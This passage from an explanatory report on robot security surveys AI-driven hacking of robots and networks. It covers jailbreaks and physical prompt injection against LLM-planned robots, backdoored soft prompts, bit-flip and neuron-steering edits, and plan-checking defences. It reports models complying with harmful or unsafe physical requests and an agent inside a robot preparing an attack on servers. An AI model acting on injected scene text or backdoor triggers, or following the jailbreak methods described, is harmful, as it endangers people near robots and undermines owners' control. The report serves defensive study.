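Counts of flaws also depend on where researchers look. A popular humanoid with 20 reported flaws may be less secure than a rare one with none, or it may just be cheaper to buy and study. Unitree's flaws are well documented partly because researchers can afford its robots. A company that pays researchers for reports may also accumulate more records than one that ignores them. Unitree paid Laflamme for reports, if the $6,700 in rewards that Modern Robotics & A.I. mentions came from the company.

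Each record also counts once, whether the flaw affects ten robots or hundreds of thousands. The total excludes undiscovered flaws and those that attackers have kept secret.

*openrobotics Vulnerabilities*, a page that collects public flaw records, lists 34 flaws since 2020 in products from Open Robotics, the organisation behind the widely used Robot Operating System. Code that exploits 22 of them is public. None appears in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. However, a flaw enters that catalogue only when there is reliable evidence of an attack, and few robot owners can collect such evidence.

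### Demonstrations and real attacks

In May 2024, intruders took control of Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American homes. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported in October 2024 that the intruders had steered the machines remotely and shouted racist abuse through the speakers.

Surve and colleagues knew of no major publicly documented cyberattack on humanoids as of August 2025. The later G1 disclosures came from researchers looking for flaws, as did the Shark, Energize Lab and Vision 60 cases. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports no public evidence that criminals used the Shark flaw. Headlines can blur the difference between a flaw and an attack. TechRadar's, for example, presents industrial robots as malware targets, but the article describes a flaw that attackers could use.

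A lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none have occurred. An owner whose robot suddenly swings an arm may suspect a faulty sensor and never look for an intruder. An intruder who only watches through the cameras may leave no visible sign. Still, attacks may be rare, because there are few humanoids and someone who wants money or information can usually attack ordinary computers more easily.

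Researchers disagree about how much they can learn about robot security before real attacks provide evidence. Surve and colleagues built a scoring system from published research and applied it to three humanoids: Pepper, the G1 EDU and Digit. The robots' security scores ranged from 39.9% to 79.5%. Mayoral-Vilches objects that such frameworks try to organise knowledge that barely exists. He points out that specialists in ordinary computer security learned from real incidents, such as the WannaCry attack, which changed how organisations install updates. He thinks taking robots apart reveals mistakes that a general model would not predict.

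The G1's shared key supports his argument, because the researchers found it by examining real robots. But the scoring system still helps a buyer ask the same questions about several robots, even if the resulting percentage doesn't predict how often attackers will succeed.

### How AI changes the cost of an attack

Finding a flaw in a robot used to require specialists with plenty of time. Laflamme and his colleague, who both already knew how to take such systems apart, split the cost of a Go2 and spent seven days working on it in the colleague's home.

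AI reduces the expertise an attacker needs. In April 2026, IOActive (2026), another security company, described a study in which an AI agent from Alias Robotics tested consumer robots. The agent received only each product's name and access to the machine, with no documentation or earlier research. It broke into a robot lawnmower, a wearable exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot. The IOActive researcher who contributed to the study concluded that the barrier of specialised knowledge "no longer exists". That is a strong conclusion to draw from three products, and both companies sell security services, but the conclusion fits results from other fields.

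The strongest of these results concerns company networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over a simulated, well-protected company network without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

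The test did not involve robots, but a robot maker's cloud service also runs on a company network. A maker with an alert security team might stop such an attack, while a young company with less protection than the simulated network might be an easier target.

Lower costs can also change which targets are profitable. If a criminal can extort $500 from a household with a hacked robot in half of all attempts, each attack brings in $250 on average. That would not cover $10,000 of expert work per attack, but it would cover an AI agent that does the same work for $200. The criminal could also spend the $10,000 once to find a flaw and then use it against thousands of households, so cheap AI adds most to the danger for robots that are rare or individually configured.

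Even with AI, exploiting the G1's Bluetooth flaws requires a person or device close to the robot, unless another compromised robot is already nearby. Attacks through the cloud don't have this requirement, so AI probably helps attackers most there.

A compromised robot can also be used to attack other computers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues installed Alias Robotics' AI agent on the G1's own computer and directed it at Unitree's servers. The agent mapped the connections and tried to log in anonymously, but the server refused. It then prepared to log in with the robot's own certificate, but the researchers withheld that step for ethical reasons. The test therefore showed that an agent can prepare such an attack from inside a humanoid, but not that the attack would have succeeded.

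AI also makes the threat harder to measure. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes how the security company VulnCheck reviews "proofs of concept", published code that is supposed to demonstrate an attack. By mid-August 2026, the company had reviewed more than 17,800 proofs of concept and related analyses. That was 87% of its total for all of 2025, at a pace almost 40% higher than in 2025. AI accounts for part of the increase, but the most common reason VulnCheck rejects a submission is that it contains no attack code.

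Defenders can use the same technology. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Anthropic's Claude models found 11 of 21 known historical bugs, as well as new ones, when researchers simply pointed them at the code. A robot maker could run such a search before releasing its software. But finding flaws faster protects owners only if the maker also repairs them and the repair reaches the robots. Only about half of the robot flaws in the Robotic Hacking Community's database have a confirmed fix, so many makers may already be struggling with repairs.

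## Can an AI robot be misdirected through what it reads, hears or was trained on?

An attacker can also misdirect a creative robot without breaking into its computer. The AI model that plans the robot's actions takes in words and images from its surroundings, and some of these can act as commands.

In a robot with a fixed program, commands come from a control panel or a program file. The camera software does only the tasks it was written for, such as measuring the position of a box. If someone prints "turn left" on the box, nothing happens, because no part of the program turns printed words into commands. A misleading picture may make the software mistake one object for another, but the robot can only perform its programmed actions, perhaps at the wrong moment.

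A planner built on a language model receives the owner's request, the camera image and the maker's standing instructions as one combined input, and uses all of it to choose the next step. Developers train such models to put the owner's request first, but this is only a learned tendency. No barrier in the software separates the owner's words from text in the camera image, such as the words on a box. Security researchers call text that exploits this weakness a prompt injection.

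The robot can't ignore all the text it sees, because it has to read labels to fetch the right medicine, and it should turn back at a "staircase closed" sign.

### Persuasion by a user

Anyone who can give a robot requests can try to use clever wording to make it do something harmful. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is wording that gets around the refusal. In June 2026, Barez described tests in which robots refused plain requests to hurt someone but complied when the researchers presented the requests as dialogue for a film.

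The film-dialogue result comes from earlier research, according to Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), which summarises a paper that Barez co-wrote. The measurements appear in Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*. They tested three systems, with a different level of access to each:

- Unitree's Go2 robot dog, a commercial product whose voice assistant used OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers could only send it requests, which they read aloud into its phone app.
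- The Jackal, a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics, with a planner based on GPT-4o. The researchers knew the planner's standing instructions and could type requests, but they could not change the software that controlled the wheels.
- Dolphins, a driving model from Nvidia. The researchers had full access to the model but used no vehicle. Dolphins only wrote driving plans for short video clips.

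For each system, they chose seven harmful actions and tried each one five times. For the two robots, these included colliding with a person and blocking an emergency exit. The table shows how many of each system's 35 trials succeeded.

| Kind of request | Go2 | Jackal | Dolphins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Request with fewer details | 34 | 32 | 35 |
| Wording from an automatic search designed for chatbots | 17 | 5 | 9 |
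| Wording from an automatic search adapted to robots | 35 | 35 | 35 |

The search designed for chatbots did worse because its prompts were often for information instead of action, or for commands the robot did not have. Knowing the robot's commands therefore helps an attacker who uses this kind of search. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, a survey from January 2026, adds that such automated methods need a lot of computing power and considerable access to the target model, which may limit their use in practice.

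Leaving out details worked almost as well and needed no search. A request to walk forward is harmful if someone is standing in the way, but the words alone give the model no reason to refuse. To catch the danger, the model would have to compare the request with what is in the room.

On the Go2, Robey and colleagues counted a trial as successful only if the robot physically performed the action. They also got the robot to switch off its obstacle avoidance, a command Unitree had made available to the model. The 35 successes in 35 trials are weaker evidence than they look, because the trials repeat only seven actions. If each action counts as one independent test, seven successes out of seven are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 65%, at 95% confidence. The language models tested are also several generations old.

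### Current models on real robot arms

Newer models refuse some harmful requests but carry out others without persuasion. In October 2026, Leet, Menon and colleagues (*Inspect Robots*, 2026) gave six models control of a pair of real robot arms. The models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model received four unsafe requests in plain words, with 20 trials per request.

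When asked to stab a baby doll, Astra, Fable, Opus and Gemini refused in most trials, but the two Sol models did not. The other requests were to put a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster and a lithium power bank in a pot of water. No model refused any of these in more than 5% of trials, although they could cause a fire or explosion and injure people in the room.

The models may not always have recognised the danger. For example, the request called the power bank a "black brick", so a model might have complied because it failed to identify the object. Stricter training in refusing harmful requests would not help in that case. Leet and colleagues did not use deceptive wording, so the trials do not show how well it works on current models.

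Robots can also act unsafely when nobody is trying to misuse them. Leet and colleagues cite another team's tests, in which a robot controlled by GPT-6 Astra damaged hardware and the team eventually had to stop. Leet and colleagues' own system therefore passes every action through "guards", programs that can limit a movement or abort the trial.

### Signs and notes in view

An attacker can misdirect a robot by putting text where its camera will see it, without needing a password or talking to the robot. A visitor could do this with a flyer, or a company with its packaging.

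The security company VicOne used a printed flyer to misdirect a robot dog at the CyberSec 2026 conference in Taiwan, according to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*. VicOne had trained the dog's vision-language-action model to take a fighting stance when it saw a picture of a boxer and to make a heart gesture when it saw a smiling woman. A researcher then placed a flyer with enlarged, bold text about combat in front of the woman's picture, and the dog threw a punch instead of making the heart gesture.

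The demonstration used a real robot, but it shows only that the effect is possible. VicOne sells security products and trained the model itself. iThome does not report the number of trials or mention a test with a harmless flyer, which would have shown whether the words caused the change or covering the picture was enough. Even if the words caused it, the model may have treated them as a cue for "boxer" rather than as an order.

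In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched automatically for misleading signs and tested them on AI systems for driving, emergency drone landing and tracking objects from the air, and on a real robotic vehicle. They report that their signs worked better than earlier attacks.

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues ran a larger and better controlled test in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026). They photographed a table with toy fruit, vegetables and three baskets, and asked three models to plan how a robot arm should sort the items. The table also held one of 20 misleading notes or, as a control, a friendly greeting. Three table layouts, three versions of the request and ten repeats brought the total to 5,670 trials. The arm never moved, so the results apply only to the planner.

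Neither the greeting nor the notes that looked like ordinary labels ever changed the plan in the way an attacker would want. Notes that appeared to carry authority, such as fake safety rules or operator's orders, succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and 63% to 80% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on the request. On Qwen3-VL-32B they succeeded in only 6% to 13%.

More detailed requests did not always help. On Gemini, notes that replaced the sorting rule succeeded in 38% of trials when the request spelled out the rule, and in none when it only named a basket. Stating a rule may have given the note something to replace.

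Samarakoon and colleagues also examined the explanations that the models wrote for their plans. In 99.9% of successful attacks, the explanation mentioned the note. The success rate is therefore almost exactly the product of two numbers:

P(success) = P(mentions the note) × P(complies, given that it mentions the note)

The table gives these numbers and the success rates with three defences.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
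|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation mentions the note | 35.1% | 52.1% | 24.2% |
| Complies, given that it mentions the note | 76.7% | 56.4% | 20.7% |
| Attack succeeds without a defence | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| With an instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| With a second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| With all detected text covered up | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o detected the notes less often than Gemini but was more likely to follow the ones it detected. The instruction to ignore text worked very well on Gemini, but GPT-4o still followed two of the notes every time the request spelled out the sorting rule.

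For the second check, the same model received the image, the original request and the proposed plan in a separate call. The image still contained the note, which could therefore mislead the checker as well as the planner. This is a common-cause failure, like two computers reading the same faulty sensor. A checker that received the request and the plan but not the note would avoid this failure, though it would also have less information about the scene.

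Covering the text blocked every attack, and none of the defences reduced performance in the control trials. But the sorting task didn't require reading. A robot that fetches medicine or finds warehouse shelves would lose information it needs if text were covered. Covering text also depends on software finding it first, which is probably harder with handwriting on a crumpled cup than with a printed note in a fixed place.

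Two of the experiment's 20 notes often worked on all three models, with average success rates of 80% and 67%. Another note always worked on Gemini with two of the three requests but never worked on GPT-4o or Qwen. A second, different model could therefore catch some misleading notes, but not all of them. All three models are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so these success rates may not apply to newer robots.

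Sound can carry misleading instructions too. Samarakoon and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers embedded instructions in audio and got past defences that checked only text. A robot that accepts speech from anyone nearby might also treat a voice from a television as a request, unless it can recognise its owner.

### Backdoors planted in training

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker adds to an AI model during training. The attacker needs access to the training data or process, but not to the finished robot's computer. To activate the backdoor, someone has to give the robot a request that contains its trigger.

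Robot makers may be exposed to hidden trigger words because many do not train their own language models. In *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Adnan Siraj Rakin points out that a maker might buy a model from a company with more computing power or more knowledge of kitchens or warehouses. An attacker at that company would need to know what the robot will be used for and how the model is built.

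Rakin and colleagues at Binghamton University tested such an attack in *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), a paper accepted for the 2026 robotics conference IROS. They left the main language model unchanged and tampered with a "soft prompt", a small set of learned numbers that the robot sends with each request to adapt the model to its job. A company could therefore inspect the main model thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

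The researchers trained the soft prompt mostly on normal household plans, but in some examples they paired a trigger word with a harmful plan. They did this for seven language models, with two triggers for each. When a request contained a trigger, the planner produced all the harmful steps in 97.3% to 100% of cases. Without a trigger, it behaved correctly in at least 99.4% of cases.

Ordinary tests would be unlikely to expose the backdoor, because the tampered planners handled everyday tasks about as well as the clean ones. In a household simulator, Al Nahian and colleagues compared the two on six such tasks, such as reading a book, with about 65 to 128 samples of each. Depending on the model, the clean planners succeeded in 37% to 69% of cases on average, and the tampered ones in 45% to 71%.

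The high attack rates were measured on written plans, not physical movements. In a single physical demonstration, a robot arm on a wheeled base made a cutting motion with a toy knife on a toy hand instead of a toy apple. This shows that a real robot can execute such a plan, but not how often it would succeed. The largest models tested had about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that lead the field today.

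Like a programming mistake, a backdoor is present in every copy, so the same trigger should work on every robot with that soft prompt.

### Checking a plan before the robot acts

A separate program can check the robot's intended actions before the motors carry them out. This can help against persuasion, misleading signs and backdoors, because the check does not depend on finding what caused the actions.

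*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a checker that examines each action just before the robot performs it, based on what the robot has observed and done so far, not on the user's wording. With this protection, AI agents carried out an average of 5.22% of the harmful actions that researchers tried to elicit through role-play. The checks added very little time.

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), from the Binghamton group, describes a system that checks a whole plan step by step. The system first removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room. A language model then assesses the first step. If the step seems safe, a second call to the model updates the description to show what the step would change. The process repeats until the plan ends or the model finds a harmful step, and the robot then stops.

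This record of changes is meant to catch harm that isn't visible in any single step. Suppose a robot puts a medicine bottle into a cardboard box, tidies the table and then throws the box away. Each action can be harmless by itself, but together they destroy someone's medicine. A checker that sees only the last step would miss the harm because it has no record of the bottle going into the box.

To test PROTEA, Altaweel and colleagues wrote 91 harmful behaviours to insert into 750 ordinary household plans. The harmful steps came one after another in the easy cases and were separated by at least five harmless steps in the hard ones. The researchers compared PROTEA with a simpler method in which a language model reads the whole plan once.

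Recall is the share of harmful plans that the checker catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The table covers three of the six models tested as judges.

| Judge | One reading: precision | One reading: recall | PROTEA: precision | PROTEA: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

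With these judges, PROTEA caught about as many harmful plans as the simpler method but produced more false alarms, stopping robots that merely approached a bin, turned on a light or threw away clean towels. The other three judges caught far fewer harmful plans when they read the plan only once, between 51% and 79%, and PROTEA raised that share substantially. All the judges had the most trouble detecting the loss of important items, such as keys or wallets.

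False alarms matter more in a home than these figures suggest, because harmful plans should be rare there. Suppose a checker stops 95% of harmful plans and 7% of harmless ones. If half the plans in a test are harmful, about 93% of its alarms are correct. If one plan in 10,000 is harmful, it will probably catch that plan but will also stop about 700 harmless ones. A robot that carries out 20 plans a day would stop needlessly more than once a day on average, and its owner might switch the checker off.

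According to *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026), studies of defences have often neglected whether they also make robots refuse harmless requests. The benchmark therefore pairs each harmful request with a harmless one for the same scene. In one pair, the robot should refuse to smash a water bottle against the counter but should agree to put it in a drawer. A checker that refuses everything would get a perfect score for security and zero for usefulness.

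PROTEA has other limits. Its history restarts with each plan, so it could miss the lost medicine if the robot packs it in a box on Monday and throws the box away on Tuesday. It would catch this only if the robot's description of the room still showed the medicine in the box. The judge also has to be trustworthy, since a backdoor in the judge could hide one in the planner. Altaweel and colleagues showed that a real robot could carry out a harmful plan and throw away medicine, but they measured PROTEA's accuracy on written plans.

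PROTEA also needs a plan in readable steps, so it would not work with Figure's Helix, whose planner passes on its goals as numbers. Other defences look for unusual patterns inside the model that controls the robot's movements. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, lists one that tries to find and remove a visual trigger before the model acts on it. It also lists a general defence for vision-language-action models, but researchers had tested it only in simulation.

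## What can someone with legitimate access do by changing a robot's settings?

A program that checks a robot's plans protects people only while it is running. A service engineer may be able to loosen the program's settings, and the robot's maker can remove the program with an update. Deliberate misadjustment, a harmful change made on purpose, requires no flaw in the software because the maker designed the robot to accept changes from both.

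### Who makes the change

Robots have adjustable settings for good reasons. An engineer who replaces a wrist sensor has to recalibrate the wrist, and an owner may want the robot to move more slowly around a frail relative. The table shows how people with legitimate access could misuse these settings.

| Who makes the change | What they can usually change | Example of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Everything, in every robot | Rules that serve the maker at the owner's expense |
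| Service engineer | Calibration, motor settings and many limits | A shifted wrist angle that makes the robot spill hot water |
| Owner or operator | Everyday settings, such as speed | A higher speed limit in a room full of people |
| Intruder posing as one of these | Whatever that person could change | A disabled force limit, using a stolen service password |

An intruder may get in remotely, as in the hacking cases, but the robot's log will show the name of the person whose password they used.

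A mistaken setting can be just as dangerous as a malicious one, for example if an engineer types 250 instead of 25. A warning message or a limit on permitted values would catch many such mistakes, but someone who means harm can ignore the warning and choose a value just inside the limit. Some changes are deliberate but not meant to hurt anyone, such as when a warehouse manager raises a robot's speed limit to meet a deadline.

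There is little evidence on how often people loosen robots' limits. In 2017, Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues published a survey of robotics specialists in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*. Only 20 of the 50 specialists replied. Of those, about 30% found the standard safety measures too limiting for some uses, and 60% had customised them. Customising can also mean adding protection, such as sensors that track people, so the 60% may include specialists who loosened nothing. For humanoids, the closest thing to a public case is the disputed claim in the lawsuit against Figure that the company removed a safety feature.

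### A helper that misleads

A very small change can turn a helpful robot into a harmful one. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) demonstrated this with two 60 cm tall Nao humanoids. One stood in for a human player and the other was its helper. Two marked spots on the floor served as buttons, one correct and one wrong, and only the helper had information on which was which. The player walked towards one of them.

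The helper had an "ethical layer", a program that ran about once a second and could override the robot's other behaviour. It worked in three steps:

1. It generated five possible actions: do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button.
2. It predicted where both robots would end up after each action. It inferred the player's destination from the direction of walking, and assumed that the player would go to any button the helper pointed at. It also assumed that the robots would stop if they came within half a metre of each other.
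3. It scored the predicted outcomes and chose the action with the highest score, provided that the highest and lowest scores differed by more than 0.2.

The preprint of the paper, Vanderelst and Winfield's *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), gives the formula for the score:

1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the player's predicted final distance from the wrong button, in metres, and e is a constant, about 2.718. If the player ends up 1 metre from the wrong button, e^(−7.5) is about 0.0006 and the score is about 0.999. If the player ends up on the wrong button, d is 0, e^(2.5) is about 12.2 and the score is 1/13.2, or about 0.076. The helper therefore prefers actions that keep the player away from the wrong button.

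Vanderelst and Winfield made the helper harmful by changing one line of code to put a minus sign in front of the score. The table shows the effect on the main options, assuming the buttons are 1 metre apart.

| Player is walking to | Helper's action | Player ends up at | Original score | Reversed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong button | Do nothing | Wrong button | 0.076 | −0.076 |
| Wrong button | Point to the correct button | Correct button | 0.999 | −0.999 |
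| Correct button | Do nothing | Correct button | 0.999 | −0.999 |
| Correct button | Point to the wrong button | Wrong button | 0.076 | −0.076 |

With the original line, the helper pointed to the correct button when the player was heading for the wrong one, and otherwise did nothing. With the minus sign, −0.076 was the highest score. The helper now pointed to the wrong button when the player was heading for the correct one, and did nothing if the player was already making a mistake.

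In a third version, the same line scored the helper's distance from the wrong button, not the player's. The helper then walked to the correct button itself and got in the player's way if the player was going there too.

The generating and predicting steps were the same in all three versions. A robot that steers people away from harm must predict what they will do, and it can use the same predictions to steer them towards harm.

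The experiment is a demonstration on a very simple task. The player was a robot that always followed the helper's pointing, but a person might stop trusting the helper after one bad tip. The researchers had written the program themselves, so they knew which line to change. The experiment does not show how long a saboteur would need to find the equivalent line in a commercial robot's software.

### Does an explicit rule make sabotage easier?

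Vanderelst and Winfield identify three risks from robots with explicit ethical rules. First, an unscrupulous maker might build in behaviour that exploits its customers. They compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which cars cut their emissions during official tests but not on the road. Second, if the robot has adjustable ethics settings, an owner or engineer might choose harmful ones, by mistake or on purpose. Third, and most serious in their view, an intruder could change the rules, perhaps in a whole fleet of driverless cars.

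The paper's conclusions became more pessimistic between the preprint and the 2018 version. The preprint still advocates ethical robots, with laws to prevent misuse, while the later version expresses serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into real robots that could endanger people. Winfield described the same change of mind in two Robohub blog posts. In *The dark side of ethical robots* (2016), he wrote that the benefits far outweighed the risks, but in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018) he was no longer sure. The experiment was the same both times, so he must have weighed the risk of tampering more heavily in 2018.

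The 2018 paper argues that explicit rules make a robot "uniquely vulnerable" because they concentrate control of its behaviour in a few places. The argument has some merit, because to make a robot without an ethical layer mislead people, a saboteur might have to write software that predicts where people will go and how they will respond. The helper already had that software, so the saboteur only had to add a minus sign to make it mislead people.

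But a modern creative robot may have those abilities without an ethical layer, because it has to recognise people and plan around them just to carry a kettle across a kitchen. If a language model does the planning, someone who can edit its standing instructions might redirect the robot with one sentence, unless the model refuses. Ordinary settings can also put as much control in a single value, as a speed limit does. Leaving out the ethical rules would therefore remove a safeguard but leave the abilities that make sabotage dangerous.

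### Editing the AI model itself

Someone can also sabotage a robot that has no explicit rules by changing its model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculated which bits in the weights would disturb the robot's movements most if changed. In one set of 50 simulated trials, changing three of these bits cut the success rate from 88% to zero, while changing 300 random bits reduced it only to 80%.

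Models that build up each movement through repeated small corrections were harder to disrupt, and it took about 100 to 300 chosen changes to do so. Gao and colleagues also tested a model of this kind on a real robot arm. The arm completed 14 of 20 tasks with the model's original weights, 16 with random changes and none with 100 chosen changes.

They considered an attacker who causes electrical faults in the robot's memory, but they made the changes in software and did not show that such an attacker could change the right bits. Someone with permission to install models on the robot could avoid this obstacle by replacing the whole file.

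A more selective edit is harder to discover. In *FlipVLA*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed 68 bits so that a model failed only when a chosen object was in view. One of the two models they tested has about 7 billion 16-bit weights, or roughly 112 billion bits in total. Backdoors planted during training have a similar effect, but this method requires no access to the training.

In simulated tests, the edited model's success rate fell to zero when the chosen object, a red mug, was added to the scene. Without an added object, the edits reduced success by at most 1.5 percentage points, so ordinary tests would probably miss them. A tester using an orange mug might notice a problem, because the success rate was 65% to 83%, compared with more than 90% for green, blue and yellow mugs.

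These edits made robots fail at their tasks, which can be dangerous but is different from making them pursue a harmful goal. Research on "steering" comes closer to that. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found groups of artificial neurons associated with words such as "fast" and "slow", and set their activity to chosen values while the model was running. In simulation, activating the "fast" groups moved the end of the robot arm about 28% further on average than activating the "slow" ones. On a real arm, only the "slow" and "low" groups clearly worked.

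*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a feedback controller that adjusts such neurons continuously. In *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), researchers instructed a model to pick up a banana and used internal edits to steer its predicted movement towards an apple. They measured the prediction, not a robot's completed movement. Such methods could help engineers correct a robot's behaviour, but someone with the same access could misuse them. A log that records only ordinary settings, such as the speed limit, would not show these changes.

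Changing an explicit rule is therefore probably an easier way to turn a robot against people than editing billions of weights. But robots with explicit rules are not uniquely vulnerable, and an inspector can check one line of code far more easily than a neural network. Experience with explicit rules is very limited. *Machine Ethics*, a 2019 overview, identified only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots.

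### Fixed rules, encryption and authentication

Vanderelst and Winfield suggest fixing the ethical rules in the software, where neither owners nor engineers can reach them, to prevent misuse of adjustable settings. This would also prevent accidental misadjustment, but the maker could still change the rules with an update, and so could an intruder with root access. If the fixed rules contained a mistake, the owner would have to wait for the maker to correct it. Some settings also have to vary, because a walking speed that suits an empty warehouse may be dangerous in a nursing home. The maker could fix a maximum speed and let owners adjust the speed below it.

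Encryption keeps people without the key from reading the rules, but it does little against an engineer who needs the key for work or an intruder who has stolen it. A digital signature is more useful for detecting changes, because the robot can check whether the rules or the model's weights are exactly the ones the key holder approved. Changing even one bit makes the check fail. But a robot that checks the file only at startup will miss later changes in memory. A signature also doesn't show whether the approved rules are safe, so an unscrupulous maker could sign harmful ones. Requiring signatures from two people would at least stop an engineer from making a dangerous change alone.

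Vanderelst and Winfield describe authentication as the robot contacting a secure server to confirm that its rules are genuine. The two versions of their paper differ on what should happen if authentication fails.

| If authentication fails | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| The whole robot is disabled (2016) | A robot with altered rules cannot act on them | A walking humanoid may fall, and anyone who blocks the connection can stop the robot |
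| Only the ethical rules are disabled (2018) | The robot keeps working, and reversed rules have no effect | Anyone who blocks the connection can remove the protection that the rules gave |

Switching off the rules would have been safe in the experiment, because the helper stood still unless its ethical layer gave it something to do. Switching them off would be much more dangerous in a kitchen robot that plans its own errands and relies on the layer to keep hot water away from children. The robot could instead store a signed copy of its last approved rules and return to it without needing a connection. Vanderelst and Winfield doubt that encryption or authentication would deter the most determined hackers, and call for regulation as well.

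Protecting the rules is also not enough if someone can change the information they rely on. If someone swaps the labels of the two buttons, the helper will calculate the player's distance from the wrong spot and direct the player to the wrong button, just as it did with the minus sign, even though its rule is the original and properly signed. A false calibration can misdirect a robot's joints in the same way.

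### Tampering with an industrial robot

A joint sensor's raw measurement usually differs slightly from the true angle, and calibration sets the correction the controller applies. If someone shifts the correction for a wrist by ten degrees, the controller will hold the wrist ten degrees off the intended angle while its own data show no error. The sensor may be undamaged, so replacing it will not help unless the technician also recalibrates the joint.

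Quarta and colleagues studied such tampering on an industrial robot arm made by ABB. They note that the simplest and most common attacker with physical access is the robot's operator. A contractor or technician who can connect a device to the controller has even more power. The researchers worked as outsiders and used software flaws, which ABB has since fixed or mitigated, but an insider might also reach the settings they changed.

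In one test, researchers halved the proportional gain of the first joint of an ABB arm. This gain is the torque the controller commands for each degree between the joint's measured and target angles. With a simple controller and a gain of 2 newton-metres per degree, a joint that needs 6 newton-metres to hold up its load settles 3 degrees below its target, where the commanded torque matches the load. With half the gain, it settles 6 degrees below. Real controllers compensate for much of this error, and the ABB arm strayed less than 2 millimetres from its normal path, but that could still be enough to ruin a precisely machined part.

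They also altered the display on the handheld unit that operators use to control the arm, so that it showed the motors off and the robot in manual mode when the motors were on and the robot was in automatic mode. Someone who relied on the display might step within reach of an arm that could start moving. The emergency stop button had its own electrical connection, but a person who thinks the motors are off has no reason to press it.

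Quarta and colleagues did not run the most destructive test, which could have driven the joints beyond their physical limits. Instead, they prepared false calibration files and relied on a lab technician's judgement that the files would damage the robot. They explain that a controller that monitors speed and position can detect a calibration change made during movement and stop the robot. A change made while the robot is still is more dangerous, because the joint may move unexpectedly as soon as the robot starts.

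The arm had user accounts, but ABB told the researchers that these were meant more to prevent mistakes than to provide security. The researchers recommend that makers require digital signatures on safety-related configuration files.

### Stuxnet and false readings

Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, is the best-known example of sabotage through machine settings. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of centrifuges separated uranium gas by spinning it at high speed. Stuxnet was an intrusion, but it reached the centrifuges' controllers through the computers that engineers used to program them, so it had much the same power as a malicious engineer.

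Many accounts of Stuxnet treat two different attacks as one, according to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013). The earlier attack closed valves to raise the gas pressure in the centrifuges. Stuxnet first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then played them back in a loop, so both the operators' screens and the automatic alarms received normal values while the pressure rose.

The plant also had separate pressure controllers, which would normally have opened valves to release the excess gas. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that Stuxnet falsified the calibration of their sensors, so that the controllers treated any pressure as normal and kept the valves closed, although nothing was wrong with their rules.

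The later attack, from 2009, raised the centrifuges' speed from the normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes. The stress on a spinning rotor increases with the square of its speed, so it rose by about 80%. About a month later, the attack slowed the centrifuges to 120 revolutions per minute and then brought them back to full speed, which took 50 minutes in all. While slowing down and again while speeding up, the rotors passed through speeds at which they vibrate strongly and can break.

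This attack did not need a recording because Stuxnet suspended the normal control program, so the speed values in the controller's memory stopped updating. Any screen that read those values would have kept showing the last normal speed. A frozen number would have looked natural because the speed was supposed to be constant.

How much damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* describes a major problem between November 2009 and late January 2010 that directly affected at least 11 cascades, or groups of connected centrifuges. Langner points out that outsiders don't know how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that something else could in theory have caused the plant's problems in 2009.

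### Why small changes are hard to notice

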